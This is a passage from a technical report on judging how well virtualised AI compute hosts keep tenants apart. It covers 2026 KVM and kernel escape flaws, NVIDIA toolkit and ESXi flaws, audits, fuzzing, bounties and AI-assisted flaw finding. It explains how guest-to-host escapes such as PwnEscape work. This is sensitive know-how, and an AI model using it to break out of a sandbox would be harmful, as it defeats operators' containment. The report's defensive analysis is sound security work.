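In November 2026 Oren Yomtov of Terra Security disclosed CVE-2026-99312, which affects KVM on AMD processors when nested virtualisation is on. According to The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026), KVM failed to restore its pointer to the outer machine's memory table when a reset signal stopped an inner virtual machine, so the processor kept using a page that the kernel had already freed.

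In a test on the cloud provider DigitalOcean, the researchers read about 127 GB of the host's memory from a virtual machine they controlled. That is slightly more than the 120 GB needed to store the weights of a model with 60 billion parameters at two bytes each. They tested writing to host memory only on their own server, where a virtual machine changed 32 bytes of the host kernel's memory.

Developers had introduced the fault in 2022 while repairing a different one, CVE-2022-3344, so operators that promptly installed that security update also got the new flaw. The patch switched KVM back to the outer machine's settings but missed the pointer. According to TecAdmin's *CVE-2026-99312 KVM Escape & NoisyTCP CVE-2026-99288*, developers also copied the patch into older kernel versions, which spread the fault to many Linux distributions.

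### PwnEscape

In August 2026 Vercel, a cloud company that runs customers' code in sandboxes, offered researchers up to $1 million in total for breaking out of them. Each sandbox is a small virtual machine, or microVM, run by Firecracker, an open-source VMM from Amazon that works with KVM. ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox* quotes Vercel as saying, "The microVM, not the container, is the security boundary".

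Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai got past that boundary using PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999), a flaw in the host kernel's IPv4 networking code rather than in Firecracker or KVM. A network packet carries a checksum so that the receiver can detect damage. To save work, a guest can leave the host to calculate the checksum and tell it where in the packet to write the result. The host did not check that this position was outside the packet's header, so writing the checksum could overwrite the header's length after the host had checked it. Later code relied on the altered length and read past the end of the packet.

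According to AlmaLinux's *PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999)* (2026), the fault came from two changes made in 2008 and 2010, and every kernel AlmaLinux had shipped contained it. The fix rejects the misplaced checksums. Gerke, in *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel*, reports that the developer responsible called the fix an extra safeguard, with a fuller check of the guest's data still to come.

On Vercel's production machines, Yibelo's team read small pieces of the host's memory, about 32 bytes per packet. They took full control of a host only on their own laboratory machines. In the Firecracker demonstration, according to iTnews, Yibelo ran Firecracker as root and without its jailer, a companion program that restricts what Firecracker can do on the host. Production systems are not meant to run it that way.

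The demonstration therefore doesn't show that a properly configured Firecracker host would have been compromised in the same way. The memory leak is harder to dismiss, because it happened inside the host's kernel, which the jailer doesn't control, and it worked against a live service. Amazon said that its EC2, Lambda and Fargate services were not affected and that their customers didn't need to take any action. Operators running their own KVM hosts with the affected kind of virtual network device had to update.

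The underlying fault was also cheap to find. Yibelo's *PwnEscape* reports that the team found it within three days and spent under $700 on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the main model in their experimental research system. Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* adds that people directed the investigation, tested the hypotheses and confirmed the results. The $700 excludes the researchers' time and the system they had built around the model. It also comes from a single successful search, so it is weak evidence of what a typical search costs.

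Rediscovering the flaw took even less effort. Adel Ka, who leads detection and response at Perplexity AI, reported finding it in under two hours after seeing a screenshot of Vercel's bounty. According to Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape*, Ka's AI assistant needed only a one-word hint, the name of the interface between guest and host. Yibelo replied that this had become much easier once developers were discussing the problem on public mailing lists. Even so, an operator can't assume that a flaw stays secret until the vendor publishes the details.

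### NVIDIA's drivers and Container Toolkit

NVIDIA's security bulletins usually describe each flaw in a sentence or two, so outsiders learn the type of mistake but rarely which check was missing. The January 2026 driver bulletin reported an integer overflow in the Linux kernel module, in which a calculation produces a number too large for the space that holds it. It also reported a use-after-free fault in the vGPU manager that a malicious guest could trigger. NVIDIA rated the severity of both at 7.8 out of 10 and listed code execution among the possible results.

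The two flaws have equal scores but can affect different parts of a system. The kernel module's flaw threatens the whole host if containers share the driver, but with pass-through it mainly threatens a single guest. The vGPU manager's flaw threatens the host and all the guests that share the GPU, but only if the operator uses vGPU.

The best-documented flaws in NVIDIA's software are in the Container Toolkit, which makes a host's GPU available inside containers. Parts of the toolkit run on the host as root, although it is neither a driver nor a hypervisor. In September 2024 the cloud security firm Wiz reported that a malicious container image could use the toolkit to reach the host's whole file system (CVE-2024-0132, severity 9.0 out of 10). The toolkit checked a file's location before using the file, and the location could change between those two steps. NVIDIA's first fix was incomplete,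 and in February 2025 the company fixed a bypass (CVE-2025-23359).

In July 2025 Wiz reported another flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, also rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity. The toolkit ran a helper program as root on the host, and the helper accepted settings from the container image without filtering out dangerous ones. Wiz could define a malicious image in three lines.

Exploiting any of these toolkit flaws requires someone to run an untrustworthy image, so a company that builds every image itself is much less exposed than an AI cloud service that accepts containers from its customers.

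### The attacks on VMware ESXi

The reports on Januscape, PwnEscape and CVE-2026-99312 mention no attacks outside research. For CVE-2026-99312, at least, this is weak evidence that there were none, because nobody had published a way to detect past attempts.

In March 2025 VMware's owner, Broadcom, disclosed three flaws in ESXi, a closed commercial hypervisor common in company data centres. Microsoft had reported the flaws, and Broadcom said it had information suggesting that attackers were already using them. The most serious, CVE-2025-22224, had a severity score of 9.3. ESXi checked a value and then used it after it could have changed, which let an administrator inside a guest take over the VMM process serving that guest. CVE-2025-22225 let an attacker in that process write to the hypervisor's kernel, and CVE-2025-22226 leaked the process's memory.

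In January 2026 the security firm Huntress described a set of attack tools that it thought probably used these flaws. File paths inside the tools pointed to development as early as February 2024. If those dates are right, attackers may have been able to escape ESXi guests for a year before its maker published a fix. An operator that checked the list of known flaws during that year would not have found these.

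### How much age and wide use count for

An operator might reasonably prefer a component that thousands of companies have run for years, because wide use is good evidence that software handles normal inputs. It can prove little about the abnormal inputs an attacker chooses, as PwnEscape shows. The faulty code was in the kernel for about 18 years and handled packets for guests on a great many hosts. But ordinary guests tell the host the correct place to write a checksum, so even trillions of their packets would never have tested what happens when a guest gives the wrong place.

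Cases like this are limited evidence about old code in general, because an 18-year-old fault gets attention for its age, and a list of such faults leaves out all the old code that has none. New code may well be worse. In 2024 the Google engineers Jeff Vander Stoep and Alex Rebert estimated that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities for its size than new code, because developers find and fix faults over time.

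KVM's history partly supports them. Wilhelm (2021), of Google's Project Zero, described an escape through AMD-specific code that had entered the kernel only months earlier. ITScape's code was also fairly new. It would be a mistake to conclude from PwnEscape that new software is safer than old.

Still, a lower average isn't enough for an admission decision, because a tenant needs only one usable fault. The estimate is also based on faults found with the methods of the time. If AI models make it cheap to search code that nobody has looked at for years, many more faults could be found in old components within a short time. Krell expects more faults aged 10 to 15 years to be found for this reason. He offers no measurements, but the low cost of finding PwnEscape makes the prediction plausible.

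A component's age can also be misleading because some of its code may be much newer. KVM dates from 2007, but a 2022 patch introduced the fault in CVE-2026-99312. Januscape and the second Container Toolkit flaw both followed incomplete fixes. A reviewer therefore has reason to examine a vendor's security fix as well as the version number.

### Faults in rarely used features

Januscape, Zapscape, CVE-2026-99312 and the flaw that Wilhelm described all depend on nested virtualisation. Many customers never use this feature, and Krell says Januscape lasted so long because the optional code lacked review. Many of the cloud providers that the researchers surveyed were safe from CVE-2026-99312 because they had not enabled nested virtualisation on AMD machines.

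Firecracker shows the same pattern. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes a fault in an optional method of connecting virtual devices. A root user in the guest could exploit the fault to crash Firecracker or possibly run code on the host. The default method did not have the fault.

Code can also become reachable without anyone deciding to use it. One part of the Linux kernel let virtual machines on IBM mainframes communicate through shared memory, and few people had examined it because it could not run on ordinary servers. Developers then reorganised it so that it could run on them. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* reports that an AI system built by the security firm XBOW found a fault in this code that could give some users root privileges. An operator that had ruled out the code in an earlier review would have needed to check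 it again after a routine kernel update.

These examples don't show that common features are safe, and PwnEscape is a direct counterexample. Researchers may also have found so many faults in nested virtualisation partly because one published flaw leads others to search the surrounding code. Either way, turning off an unused feature is worthwhile because a guest cannot escape through faults in code it cannot reach.

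A company that rents virtual machines from a cloud provider generally needs nested virtualisation if it wants to run each AI agent in a smaller virtual machine inside them. This puts a barrier around each agent but leaves the provider more exposed to the company.

### Where the hypervisor ends

Vercel's chief executive announced the PwnEscape finding as a "KVM zero day", meaning a flaw with no fix yet available. Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* repeated the description, but Yibelo's later account placed the fault outside the hypervisor.

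Whether the kernel's IPv4 code counts as part of the hypervisor is partly a matter of definition, because KVM turns the Linux kernel into a hypervisor. The definition affects what people review. A team that took "the hypervisor" to mean KVM and Firecracker could have read every line of both and missed PwnEscape.

Flaws in supporting programs can also expose the host. One in the Container Toolkit could give an attacker control of the host, although the toolkit's name suggests a packaging tool. Firecracker's jailer is meant to limit the damage if a guest escapes, but AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) describes a flaw that could make it overwrite files on the host.

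Even if everything on the host counts as the boundary, a reviewer can narrow the review to code that handles data a tenant controls, such as packets, disk requests, GPU commands and container images. A guest's network traffic, for example, passes from the virtual network device into the host's networking code. Following that path would have put the IPv4 code on the list of code to review before anyone knew of a flaw there. It would not have found the flaw, and the list would still be long.

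### Why counts of flaws do not rank vendors

Comparing two suppliers by their number of published flaws can be misleading, because that number depends both on how many faults the software contains and on how many of them people find and disclose. Suppose product A contains 100 serious faults and researchers find and disclose 10% of them in a year, while product B contains 400 and they find and disclose 1%. A will have ten newly published flaws and B will have four, although B contains four times as many serious faults.

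The share of flaws that people find varies widely. Google paid $250,000 for Januscape through a bounty programme for KVM, and Vercel's challenge drew researchers to the Linux code around it. Published source code also makes searching easier. A closed product with few customers may have few known flaws mainly because nobody has looked for them.

Vendors also count flaws differently. The Linux kernel's CVE team assigns a CVE number to almost any bug fix that might affect security, even if nobody has demonstrated an attack. The security firm Depthfirst counted 5,976 kernel flaws that appeared in part of 2026. When the maker of a closed driver finds a fault internally, it can fix the fault without announcing it.

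Many of those kernel entries will not apply to a particular server. For example, a count of Linux flaws would include Fragnesia, one of the better-known kernel flaws of 2026, but AWS (2026) noted in May that Amazon Linux did not include the module containing it.

Severity scores do not solve the problem, because organisations score the same flaw differently.

| Flaw | Linux kernel CVE team | Red Hat | Reason for the difference |
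|---|---|---|---|
| Januscape | 8.8 | 7.8 | Red Hat considers the attack harder to carry out |
| PwnEscape | 9.3 | 8.8 | Red Hat assumes that the attacker needs some privileges in the guest |
| CVE-2026-99312 | 8.8 | 5.6, later 7.8 | Red Hat at first expected only crashes, not stolen or altered data |

Red Hat's score for CVE-2026-99312 rose within five days of the first press reports, so an operator that relied on the early score would have ranked the repair too low. Red Hat explains that scores for open-source components depend on details such as the version and how the vendor built it. The assumption behind PwnEscape's lower score matters if a guest runs an AI agent under an account with few privileges, but not for a cloud provider whose customers already have root access in their own virtual machines.

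*AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) compares how five products isolate code from the host, using six measures. One is published flaws, and others include the amount of host code exposed to the guest, the speed of repairs and how thoroughly developers test with malformed inputs. The paper concludes that no single measure is enough to compare the products. The design measures clearly separated broad types of sandbox, but not products of the same type.

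A flaw record is more useful for checking a particular configuration. For an operator with Intel hosts, nested virtualisation turned off and the usual virtual network devices, Januscape and Zapscape do not apply, because guests cannot reach the shadow code. CVE-2026-99312 affects only AMD processors, and ITScape affects only Arm. That leaves PwnEscape, the only one of these 2026 KVM escapes whose fault was outside KVM.

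## Source review, testing and outside audits

Finding flaws that are not already on record requires searching the code. The results support only the claim that competent people or tools examined a stated part of the software, in a stated way, and found these faults. If the report omits the scope and method, a reader can't tell a sound component from one that the reviewers barely examined.

Vendors describe very different kinds of work as an independent review or assessment:

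- In a design review, the reviewers read documents and question the engineers. They can find a missing safeguard, such as an administrator's command that nobody logs. They can't find a programmer's slip, because they don't see the program.
- In a source audit, the reviewers read the code itself. They can find the slip, but only in the files they have time to read.
- In a penetration test, they attack a running system. Success proves that a flaw is real in that configuration. Failure shows only that this team could not get in during the days it had.
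- In a vendor questionnaire, the vendor describes its own practices and nobody else looks at anything. The answers are still useful as promises that a customer can write into a contract.

### NCC Group's review of AWS Nitro

AWS's virtual machines run on Nitro, a combination of custom cards, a security chip and a small hypervisor. AWS hired the security firm NCC Group in the last quarter of 2022 to review Nitro's design, according to Redford's *Public Report* (2023). Liguori's *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* quotes the main result: "As a matter of design, NCC Group found no gaps" that would compromise AWS's security claims.

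NCC upheld all seven claims, including that no AWS employee can log in to a host, that no administrative command can read customers' content, and that hosts run only tested and signed software.

The French edition of the report, *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), describes several weeks of discussion and analysis, including interviews with senior engineers. Redford and Kuan read AWS's internal documents on an AWS system and took no copies. They ran no practical tests and did not examine the implementation in depth. The scope excluded the Nitro hypervisor, the firmware, the cards and the software on the cards, and they wrote that they could not vouch that AWS had built the system as designed.

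This is useful evidence about AWS's own staff, since a design with no login mechanism is much safer than one that relies on a rule against logging in. It provides almost no evidence about hostile customers, because NCC could uphold all seven claims without learning whether a guest could break out of the hypervisor. On signed software, Redford and Kuan also rely partly on motive, saying that everyone with authorised access has an incentive to prevent tampering. That may be true of most employees, but not of one who has been bribed.

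In a later post describing Nitro's hardware and "minimal hypervisor", AWS wrote that third parties like NCC Group "have independently validated" its approach. A hurried reader could easily take this to mean that NCC had examined the hypervisor.

### Google's reviews with Intel and AMD

Google's reviews of the processor features behind confidential virtual machines went much deeper, because Intel and AMD gave its researchers source code.

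In 2023 Google published a nine-month review of Intel's TDX, carried out with Intel before the feature's general release. The team considered 81 possible lines of attack and confirmed 10 security issues, which Intel fixed. Intel also made five changes as extra protection. Later reviewers can use the list of 81 to see what the team tried and look for what it missed.

The 2023 review was thorough, but it did not cover features that Intel added later, including the ability to move a running protected machine from one host to another. In February 2026 the two companies published a review of the newer version, TDX 1.5. They reported five more vulnerabilities and about three dozen lesser weaknesses and suggestions. At least one of the vulnerabilities could have let a hostile host defeat the protection entirely.

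The review with AMD, published in 2022, focused on the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor whose firmware manages SEV-SNP, AMD's version of the protection. Google's researchers read the source, wrote their own tests and found 19 vulnerabilities, which AMD fixed.

In 2025 another Google team showed that AMD processors, including the generation from that review, would accept forged microcode, the low-level instructions that define how a processor behaves. AMD had used an unsuitable function to compute the hash that its signature covers. An attacker with administrator rights on the host could exploit this mistake to undermine SEV-SNP, which is supposed to withstand a hostile host. The flaw was present throughout the earlier review, in a neighbouring mechanism.

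Audits have continued to find flaws in these processors. In February, AMD (2026) published a bulletin listing flaws that internal and third-party audits had found in its EPYC server platforms. One flaw could let a privileged attacker switch on a debugging interface inside the chip, and AMD rated its severity 8.7 out of 10.

The number of flaws an audit finds is no better than a count of published flaws for ranking products, because it mostly reflects how much access the reviewers had and how long they looked. Researchers without the vendor's help start with much less information. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) attributes the difficulty of analysing NVIDIA's protected mode to a scarcity of detailed specifications.

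### Reviews of private AI services

Google and Meta have both built services that run AI models on users' private data inside protected hardware, and both hired outside reviewers.

NCC Group assessed Google's Private AI Compute between April and September 2025. It found that an attacker might use timing differences in the relay that hides users' network addresses to work out who sent a request. Google considered the risk low because traffic from many users would obscure the signal. NCC also found three faults in the attestation code that could interrupt the service. Overall, it concluded that Google had limited the risk of exposing users' data "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so", which means users still depend on Google as a company.

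Trail of Bits, another security firm, examined Meta's Private Processing, which summarises WhatsApp messages, before its launch. It reported 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. In one case, the protected machine read settings from a file after the hardware had measured the machine's software. A hostile host could have used those settings to make the machine load extra code without changing the measurement. Meta fixed the flaw.

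Here the fault was in how Meta had assembled the parts. An operator could buy a well-audited processor and hypervisor and still make this mistake when connecting them, so auditing the components can't replace reviewing the finished system.

### The Open Compute Project's S.A.F.E. programme

Large data-centre companies have long paid for private audits of the firmware they buy. Each company repeats the others' work, and smaller operators never see the results. In 2023 the Open Compute Project, an industry body that shares data-centre designs, started the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement programme (S.A.F.E.) so that many customers could use one review. It expected the programme to reduce the cost and duplication of device audits (Open Compute Project, 2023).

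A review has seven steps, which Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023) and a guide by NCC staff, Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025), in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, set out:

1. The device vendor chooses an approved reviewer. A technical committee approves reviewers, mainly on the strength of sample reports, and puts new ones on a year's probation. A firm that the vendor controls cannot review that vendor's products, and nor can an affiliate of a company that sells exploits.
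2. The two agree on a scope. Scope 1 covers the source code and architecture, scope 2 adds the boundaries between components, and scope 3 adds physical attacks such as disturbing the chip's power supply.
3. The reviewer assesses the vendor's threat model, or writes one if there is none, and then examines the device. In scope 1 this is mostly specialists reading the source by hand, looking for built-in passwords, memory errors, leftover debugging functions and ways around the firmware's signature check.
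4. The reviewer gives the vendor a detailed private report.
5. The vendor repairs what it chooses to repair, and the reviewer tests the repairs.
6. If the vendor asks for it, the reviewer writes a short report and signs it cryptographically. The short report summarises the scope, lists vulnerabilities with their severity scores and identifies the firmware by its hash.
7. The vendor or the reviewer publishes the short report in the project's public repository. The vendor cannot claim S.A.F.E. endorsement for that firmware until it is there.

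The hash ties the report to one exact release. If the report covers release 1.4, it does not apply to an operator whose cards run release 1.5. The reviewer can assess 1.5 by examining what changed, which should cost less than a new review, but somebody still has to commission the work.

Kondziela and colleagues explain that a S.A.F.E. review has no pass or fail result. The reviewer can refuse to issue a short report if the vendor supplied too little information, but a published report may still list serious flaws that have not been fixed. The firmware maker AMI nevertheless called its result a "certification award".

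The vendor decides whether to publish the short report at all, so the repository may overrepresent firmware that did well. The vendor can also embargo a finding, normally for up to 90 days, and omit it from the short report in the meantime. A short report with no findings may mean that the reviewer found nothing, that the vendor fixed everything, or that a fix is still pending. The limits of the review, such as code the reviewer couldn't examine, go into the private report, which a large customer can request under a confidentiality agreement.

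Not all audit reports are secret. Under S.A.F.E., NCC Group reviewed Caliptra, an open design for the part of a chip that starts first and measures the rest, and the full report is public.

*OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework* (Bryankel, 2023) describes the accelerator maker AMD as one of the first companies to prototype publishing a short audit, for its MI300X GPUs. AMD also said in the Open Compute Project announcement that it was part of the programme. A prototype from 2023 does not cover today's MI300X firmware or AMD's other cards. An operator using any maker's accelerators can search the repository for the hash of the exact firmware it plans to run. If the hash is missing, that firmware has no S.A.F.E. endorsement.

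Until 2026 the programme also lacked a standard for what a device should be able to do. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, which promotes the S.A.F.E. services of the test company Keysight, describes a companion set of requirements released in January 2026. For example, accelerators must refuse older firmware versions and let another device check a measurement of what they are running. If a device falls short, the reviewer records whether it is still secure. Buyers can compare products against a common list, but must judge the reviewer's explanations themselves.

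### Fuzzing

Reading code is slow, so developers also test it automatically. A fuzzer runs a program over and over with altered inputs and watches for crashes. The most successful kind is coverage-guided:

1. The fuzzer starts with a few valid inputs.
2. It changes one slightly and runs the program, recording which parts of the code execute.
3. If the change reached code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer keeps the new input and builds on it. Otherwise it usually throws the input away.
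4. It repeats this, often thousands of times a second. Extra checks inside the program stop it at the first invalid memory access, which might otherwise go unnoticed.

A hypervisor's input is anything a guest can do, such as writing to a virtual device's registers, filling a buffer that the host will read, or executing an instruction the hypervisor must handle. After each attempt, the fuzzer restores a saved copy of the machine so one test does not affect the next. *HyperPill* (Bulekov et al., 2024) fuzzed a snapshot of a running hypervisor in an emulator. Because the method needed only the snapshot, it also worked on closed-source products. It found 26 new bugs across QEMU, Microsoft's Hyper-V and Apple's virtualisation software.

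GPU drivers are harder to fuzz because a single bad command reaches little of their code. A program has to open the device, reserve memory, create a queue and attach the memory to the queue, and each command after the first needs an identifier that the driver returned for an earlier one. Suppose a bug lies behind six such commands and a random guess gets each of them right once in 100 tries. Blind guessing would need about 10¹² attempts, or 32 years at 1,000 a second. A coverage-guided fuzzer that kept each correct step would need about 600 attempts. In practice it does much worse, because the driver may accept a wrong value and fail only later.

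The hardware also makes GPU drivers harder to test. A developer can run hundreds of copies of a compression library on one server, but a GPU driver normally needs a GPU, and data-centre cards are expensive and in demand. A bad command can also hang the card, and a saved copy of the computer's memory does not include the GPU's internal state.

Jung and colleagues addressed both problems in *Moneta*, a paper for the 2025 NDSS security conference. They ran ordinary GPU programs on a real machine, saved the driver's state partway through and recorded the exchanges between the driver and the GPU. They then restored the driver in virtual machines without GPUs and fuzzed it while playing back the recorded responses. This let them start far into a long sequence of commands and run many tests at once. They tested drivers for NVIDIA, AMD and Arm GPUs and found five previously unknown bugs.

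Finding only five flaws in software of this size is weak evidence that few remain. The recordings limited the search to states that ordinary programs had reached, and a replayed response can't show how a real card would react to a command it had never received. The method also leaves out the card's firmware.

### What a million clean tests show

People often report fuzzing as a number of tests without a crash, and a simple calculation turns that number into a bound. Let *p* be the chance that one randomly chosen input makes the program fail. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent tests is

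(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is large, this is small, and a clean run would be surprising. Setting it equal to 5% gives the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After a million clean tests, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a million random inputs cause a failure.

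Random testing is valuable for guarding against accidental failures but close to worthless against attacks, because attackers choose their inputs deliberately. If a driver fails only on one particular 64-bit value, random tests will almost certainly miss it, just as they would miss a backdoor's secret trigger, while an attacker who has read the code can send that value on the first try.

A coverage-guided fuzzer is much better at finding such cases, but its inputs are not independent random samples either, so 3/*n* does not strictly apply. The number of distinct operations the tests reach is usually more informative than the number of tests.

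Even full code coverage can miss a flaw. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a 16-year-old fault that Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg, a video library and one of the most heavily fuzzed programs in existence. FFmpeg numbered the sections, or slices, of each video frame from zero, and used the number 65,535 to mark unused positions in a table. If a frame had 65,536 slices, the last one received the same number as the "unused" marker, and the program wrote outside its memory. Real video has a handful of slices per frame, and fuzzers could execute the faulty lines repeatedly without ever building a frame that triggered the fault.

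### Estimating the flaws that reviewers missed

If two reviewers search the same code, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how much both have missed. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

Suppose reviewer A finds 20 flaws and reviewer B finds 15, and 5 are on both lists. B found 5 of A's 20, so B's success rate seems to be 25%. If B's 15 findings are 25% of all the flaws, there are

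20 × 15 / 5 = 60

Together the reviewers found 30 different flaws, which suggests that another 30 remain.

The result is sensitive to small changes. With 4 flaws in common the estimate would be 75, and with 6 it would be 50. It also depends on assumptions that rarely hold for software:

- Every flaw has to be equally easy to find. In practice, both reviewers find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.
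- The reviewers have to work independently. Two people who trained together or use the same tool tend to miss the same things, which also makes it too low.
- They have to search the same code. If A spent most of the time on memory management and B on networking, the overlap will be small and the estimate too high.
- They have to agree on what counts as one flaw. A may report a missing check once, while B lists the five places where it matters.

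An estimate of total flaws based on the overlap between two reviewers' findings can be far too low if some flaws are much harder to find than others. For example, a driver might have 40 easy flaws, each of which a reviewer has a 50% chance of finding, and 400 hard ones, each with a 1% chance. On average, two reviewers working independently would find 24 flaws each, with about 10 in common. Multiplying their counts and dividing by the number in common gives an estimate of about 57 flaws, although the driver contains 440.

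The calculation is therefore most useful as a warning. If two competent teams search the same driver and share almost no findings, many flaws probably remain. Near-total agreement is harder to interpret, because the teams may have found nearly everything or may both have found only the flaws that are easy to find.

### kvmCTF

A vendor can also invite outsiders to look for flaws. Google opened kvmCTF, its bounty programme for KVM, in 2024. A participant reserves time on a test host, receives control of a guest and tries to attack the host's kernel. Google pays $250,000 for a full escape, $100,000 for the ability to write anywhere in the host's memory, $50,000 for the ability to read anywhere in it, and smaller sums for lesser effects such as a crash. Only previously unknown flaws count. Google paid the prize for Januscape through this programme.

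A paid claim is strong evidence of a flaw, because the attack worked on a real machine that Google had set up. An unclaimed prize is much weaker evidence that the software is secure, because researchers may have little financial reason to try for it. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of finding an escape can expect to earn $12,500, which won't pay for months of specialist work. Someone who already has an escape may earn more by selling it to a government or using it.

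A bounty's rules also determine what researchers look for. kvmCTF requires a flaw in KVM itself, so it would have given researchers little reason to look for something like PwnEscape, whose fault was in the kernel's networking code. Vercel's broader bounty, which covered any way out of its sandbox, was better suited to finding it.

### Review by AI models

AI models have made searching for vulnerabilities far cheaper. Carlini and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, put a program and its source code in a container with no internet access and asked a model to find a vulnerability. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. Separate copies then worked through the files, starting with the highest-rated. They read the code, formed a hypothesis and ran the program to test it. Another copy checked each report and rejected trivial ones.

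About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000. They produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old fault that let an attacker crash a machine over the network. The run that found this fault cost less than $50, but the team pointed out that nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

One of the model's findings was a flaw in a VMM, the kind of software that keeps tenants apart. Cloud companies use this VMM in production, and it is written in a memory-safe language. Such languages normally prevent a program from reading or writing outside the memory it owns, but languages such as Rust let programmers mark sections where the usual checks don't apply. A VMM needs some of these sections because it has to handle raw memory addresses to work with hardware. The flaw was in one of them, and a malicious guest could use it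 to write to a host process's memory outside the intended area.

The model could not turn the flaw into an escape. According to Carlini and colleagues, a guest could easily use the flaw to disrupt the host, and might conceivably combine it with other flaws to do more. Anthropic did not name the VMM because its developers had not yet fixed the flaw. Instead, it published a hash of its evidence so that it could later prove what it knew in April 2026. Until Anthropic releases the matching document, outsiders can't judge how serious the flaw was.

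Memory-safe languages are still useful despite this finding. The finding gives reviewers a place to start, because the exceptions to memory safety are marked in the source and are normally a small part of it.

Anthropic reported thousands of other serious vulnerabilities, and its evidence for them varies. Human experts checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. That is a good record, but it covers a small part of the total and does not measure how many flaws the model missed. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a commentary on the announcement, noted that Anthropic had not said how many of the thousands it had validated, and said the limited release had "elements of a publicity stunt". Anthropic sells AI models, so it benefits if readers believe the claims. But OpenBSD's and FFmpeg's developers have fixed flaws that the model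 found, and outsiders using a different company's model found PwnEscape.

The low rate of false alarms also applies mainly to memory errors. The team reported no false positives in FFmpeg because a standard tool can confirm that a program wrote outside its memory. Flaws such as a missing password check on an administrator's command can't be confirmed this way, because somebody has to know what the designers intended.

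### Whether cheap search makes a clean result worth more

One view is that a clean review is now stronger evidence of security than it used to be. A human team has a few weeks and reads the riskiest files, while a vendor can have a model search every file many times and repeat the process for each release.

The strength of a clean result as evidence depends on how likely the search was to find a flaw if one existed. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 50% chance that a VMM contains an escape flaw. If the search would find such a flaw nine times in ten, a clean result lowers that chance to about 9%. If it would find one only a quarter of the time, the chance falls to about 43%, which hardly changes the decision. Running the same model a thousand times does not solve this, because the runs share blind spots.

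A vendor can measure how well an AI model finds flaws by giving it an old version of the vendor's own code and counting how many of the since-repaired flaws it finds. The model's training data must not include descriptions of those flaws, or the model may reproduce the descriptions instead of finding the flaws in the code. Without this success rate, readers can't tell how likely it is that a clean AI review missed something.

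The other view is that an unsearched component is harder to accept when searching is cheap. When finding an escape took a specialist several months, few attackers would make that effort for an obscure driver, which gave it some protection. If a search costs a few thousand dollars, an attacker can afford to try many obscure drivers, and somebody is more likely to find the flaws they already have. Secrecy also protects closed code less, since Carlini and colleagues also used their model to analyse software without its source.

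Both views can be right, because the first concerns how many flaws remain and the second concerns how soon an attacker finds one. The second is more pressing for an operator. It assumes only that attackers have the resources to search, while assessing the first requires a success rate that few vendors publish. Operators can reasonably ask the maker of a hypervisor or GPU driver which model it used, on which release and files, and how many findings are still open.

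The last item is important because finding flaws has become faster than fixing them. When Anthropic published its account, developers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that the model had found. A vendor that has just finished a large search may therefore have a long list of known, unrepaired flaws. That is still better than leaving attackers to find them, but for a few months the product is not much safer than before.

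Installing an update that hasn't been searched for flaws may also be better than keeping an old version with a flaw that attackers are already using. A search that finds no flaws can become outdated even if the code doesn't change. In tests on about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 produced one crash at the third of five severity levels and none above it, while Mythos Preview, a model about two months newer, took full control of ten fully patched programs. A vendor that had searched those ten programs with Opus 4.6 could have truthfully reported that it found no way to take them over.

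## What a mathematical proof of a hypervisor establishes

Testing and review, by people or AI models, cover only some of the things a program can do, while formal verification can cover all of them because it involves reasoning about the code instead of running it on chosen inputs. How useful a proof is to an operator depends on the property proved, the parts of the program included in the mathematical model and the assumptions made about everything else.

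### Specification, model and refinement

Suppose a toy hypervisor runs two virtual machines, A and B. It divides memory into fixed-size blocks called pages and keeps an ownership table recording which machine each page belongs to. Its *move* operation takes a page from B and gives it to A.

A specification describes what an operation should do. For *move*, it could have two parts:

- Precondition: B owns page *p*.
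- Postcondition: A owns *p*, *p* contains only zeros, and nothing else has changed.

The implementation model describes what the code does, including details that the specification leaves out. The code might store the ownership table as an array of bytes, with 1 for A and 2 for B, and clear the page in a loop. Somebody then has to prove that the loop ends, clears the whole page and never writes outside it.

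Refinement connects the two descriptions. Write *R(c, s)* if the code's state *c* represents the specification's state *s*. The code refines the specification if, whenever *R(c, s)* holds and the code can go from *c* to *c′*, there is a state *s′* such that

the specification allows *s → s′*, and *R(c′, s′)* holds.

Everything the code can do then corresponds to something the specification allows.

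Most such proofs also need invariants, statements that are true at the start and remain true after every operation. The processor in the toy system finds each guest's memory through a separate translation table rather than the ownership table, so the hypervisor must maintain the invariant that a guest owns every page in its translation table. A version of *move* that changed the owner but left the page in B's translation table would break this invariant, and the proof would fail at that operation.

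Januscape and CVE-2026-99312 were mistakes of this general kind, since KVM freed a page while something still pointed to it. An attempt to prove that KVM never does this would have failed at the faulty code.

### Noninterference

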